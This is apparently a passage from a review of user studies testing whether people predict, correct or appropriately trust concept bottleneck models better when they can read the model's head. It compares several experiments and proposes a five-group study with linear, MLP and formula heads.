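Critics of unreadable heads assume that people who see how the concepts combine can predict, correct or rightly distrust a model better than people who can only see and change the concepts. Node counts and corrections simulated by an oracle can't test this assumption. Several experiments with human participants are relevant, but most kept the same kind of head throughout and varied only what people could see or do.

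### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models in two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Both models had a linear head and six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Each person classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of them.

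| What people saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did significantly better than people without help in both studies. They did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the label, which is all that a black box would give them. But they were right about 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

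Being able to change the concepts raised accuracy by at most one point. About a third of the people who had this option never used it. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose to edit concepts may be more motivated, although the same exclusion made no real difference on the emails. The edits were mostly sensible. On the sparrows, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model detected wrongly and 5% of those it detected correctly.

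Participants did not see the head's weights. The instructions told them which class each concept pointed to, and that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different labels because the label also depends on how strongly the model detects each one. They therefore knew the direction of each concept's effect but could not work out the label from the screen. A developer could not always write such instructions for an MLP head, because the direction of a concept's effect can change from case to case.

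A visible formula would have added very little on the sparrows. All six concepts differ between the two species, and the dataset labels concepts by species, so the head trained on only two patterns, which are exact opposites. With Bogani and colleagues' training method, all six weights should be equal in size, so the head works as a vote among the concepts in which confident detections count more.

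The concept names were also a problem, because the model learned "brown crown" from the dataset but participants saw this concept as "crested head". Anyone who looked for a crest and corrected the score was overwriting a judgement about colour. The groups may also have differed in attentiveness. In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues excluded 130 people who had no help and nine who could edit concepts, all for failing an attention check.

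### Doctors and blackjack players with an MLP head

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people worked with models that had an MLP head. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed skin lesions from ten photographs, with help from a 22-concept model. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards. Some participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's answer update.

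The doctors were right 78% of the time, and the model was right about 70% of these photographs. Seven of the doctors changed concepts a total of 93 times, but only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concept values more accurate, but not the diagnosis. Doctors who changed concepts were about as accurate as those who did not (78.6% and 78.0%).

This result is much weaker than the simulated corrections on knees and birds would suggest. Furby and colleagues infer that the model weighs the concepts differently from the doctors. A doctor could check this with a linear head by looking up the weight of the concept she had just changed, but with the MLP head she sees only that the diagnosis stayed the same. However, the experiment had no linear head for comparison, and the concepts may not determine the diagnosis closely enough, as in Shin and colleagues'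 simulated corrections on skin photographs.

Furby and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with the model. Doctors agreed with its original diagnosis on 66% of the photographs where they changed a concept and on 82% of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that changing concepts brings trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Blackjack players instead agreed with the model more often when they had changed concepts (87% versus 77%).

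Seeing the concepts improved blackjack play. With the more accurate model, players who saw only its advice chose the right move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for those who also saw the concepts. Changing the concepts brought no significant gain in accuracy, so Furby and colleagues warn that letting people change them may lead people to trust a model too much. Each blackjack group had only 13 players. The sliders also let players set yes-or-no concepts to values in between, which Bogani and colleagues criticise as confusing.

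### A visible formula and a hidden one

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested directly whether it helps people to see a formula. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people saw the formula and others did not, and in most of the experiments it used either two features or eight. The effects differed by task:

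- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the two-feature formula were better than all the other groups at guessing what price the model would give. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst.
- **Following the model.** On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model more closely than people who used the hidden eight-feature one. Both groups would have done better, on average, to copy its predictions.
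- **Catching its mistakes.** One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not.

The last effect appeared in all four experiments except the third, where people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

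The researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. The readable formula therefore helped the people who examined the model beforehand, but not the people who used it one apartment at a time. This fits Debot and colleagues' argument for checking a head before anyone uses it.

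### Reading compared with changing inputs

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment closest to the dispute about interventions, in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They asked 199 people to learn how a linear model used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants to a graduate school. Some people saw a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision, some could change the attributes and see the resulting decision, and some had both. Everyone then answered 12 quiz questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. The table gives average scores, calculated from the paper's regression.

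| | Attributes fixed | Attributes changeable |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions hidden | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Contributions shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |

A control group that saw only a list of the attributes scored 4.6. People learned more from changing the inputs of a hidden model than from looking at the contributions without changing anything. This is the best evidence from human participants for the view that interventions are enough. For people who could change the attributes, the chart added only 0.6 points, which is close to the margin of error. People who could change attributes took four to five minutes longer, and neither feature affected how much people trusted the model.

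But the model was linear, so each attribute had a fixed effect that people could find by changing it once. Cheng and colleagues did not test a nonlinear model, and people might learn less about one by changing its inputs.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports an experiment that varied the type of model. Participants received a written-out decision tree, logistic regression or neural network. They could work out the output for a given input with all three. When the input changed slightly, they could work out the new output for the tree and the logistic regression, but there was no good evidence that they could do so for the neural network. When a user changes a concept in a bottleneck model, the computer calculates the new output, so this result matters mainly for people who have to predict a model's output without running it.

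### The same bird concepts with different heads

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, compared different heads on the same 278 bird concepts. Their own head is readable but nonlinear, because it adds terms for pairs of concepts:

score = b + Σ wᵢĉᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ √(ĉᵢĉⱼ).

It identified 77.9% of the birds, compared with 74.5% for a linear head and 76.8% for a neural network.

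In the user study, 150 people tested each version. They first saw eight photographs of birds, each with the seven terms that had contributed most to the model's choice between two species. They then saw the terms for five more birds, without the photographs, and guessed which species the model had chosen. For the neural network, a method called LIME produced the terms by fitting a linear formula to the network's behaviour around one input.

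People guessed correctly 71% of the time with the pairwise head, 67% with the linear head and 65% with the neural network, compared with 50% by chance. They did significantly better with the pairwise head than with either of the others. So a readable nonlinear head can be more accurate than a linear one and easier to follow, at least when it is a short list of terms.

The two-point difference between the linear head and the neural network is too small to support a firm conclusion. Unlike users of a bottleneck model, the participants interpreted explanations of decisions the model had already made, and they could not change a concept or give their own opinion about the bird. Participants who used the neural network also depended on LIME's approximation, which may be a worse guide to an MLP head than trying out changes on the head itself.

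### How many concepts people can use

A readable head is of little use if people can't judge the concepts it combines. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 people, who looked at photographs of scenes and marked which concepts were present. A program used their answers to compute a linear score for each of four kinds of scene, and the highest-scoring scene counted as their prediction of the model's answer. A fourth group saw example photographs instead of concepts.

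| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the image that people recognised | 72% | 61% | 57% | not applicable |
| Median time per image | 17 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 65% | 63% | 64% | 60% |

The researchers used only images for which the true concepts gave the right answer, and the program did all the arithmetic, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The errors therefore came from judging the concepts, not from combining them, so a simpler head would not have prevented them.

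When people saw the accuracy of explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and chose between them, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32, far below the 112 concepts of the standard bird model. Dubey and colleagues found a lower limit for explanations of single decisions. People guessed best with seven terms and did worse with more. These limits apply to what a person considers at one time, so a birder can stay within them by reading a large linear head a few weights at a time.

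### The missing comparison

The studies varied different things, and few of them varied the head:

| Study | Inputs | Type of model | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues | learned concepts | linear | seeing the label, seeing concepts, changing concepts |
| Furby and colleagues | learned concepts | MLP | seeing concepts, changing concepts, heat maps, the model's accuracy |
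| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | facts about apartments | linear | seeing the formula, number of features |
| Cheng and colleagues | facts about applicants | linear | seeing contributions, changing inputs |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | concepts that people marked | linear | number of concepts |
| Dubey and colleagues | learned concepts | linear, pairwise, neural network | the head |

Of these studies, only the one by Dubey and colleagues compared a linear head with a neural network on the same concepts, and that comparison did not involve people who could change the concepts. An experiment to fill this gap could train a linear head, an MLP head and a short nonlinear formula on the same ten yes-or-no concepts from the same encoder. The label would have to depend on combinations of concepts, because otherwise the MLP might learn nearly the same rule as the linear head.

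Every participant would see the concepts and the label and could change any concept. One group would also see its linear head, and another would see its nonlinear formula. Two more groups would use the same heads without seeing them, which would separate the effect of reading a head from the effect of its form. The fifth group would use the MLP. The researchers would pick cases where all three heads give the same label, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their two formulas.

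Participants would predict the model's label for combinations they had not tried, classify cases that include some the model gets wrong, and look for a planted fault, such as a finding that lowers a grade it should raise. If interventions are enough, the MLP group should do about as well as the groups that can read their label heads. If the critics are right, the MLP group should do worse on untried combinations and miss the fault more often. Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed about 85 people per group to detect a small effect, so five groups would take about 425 people, fewer than they recruited for their two studies.
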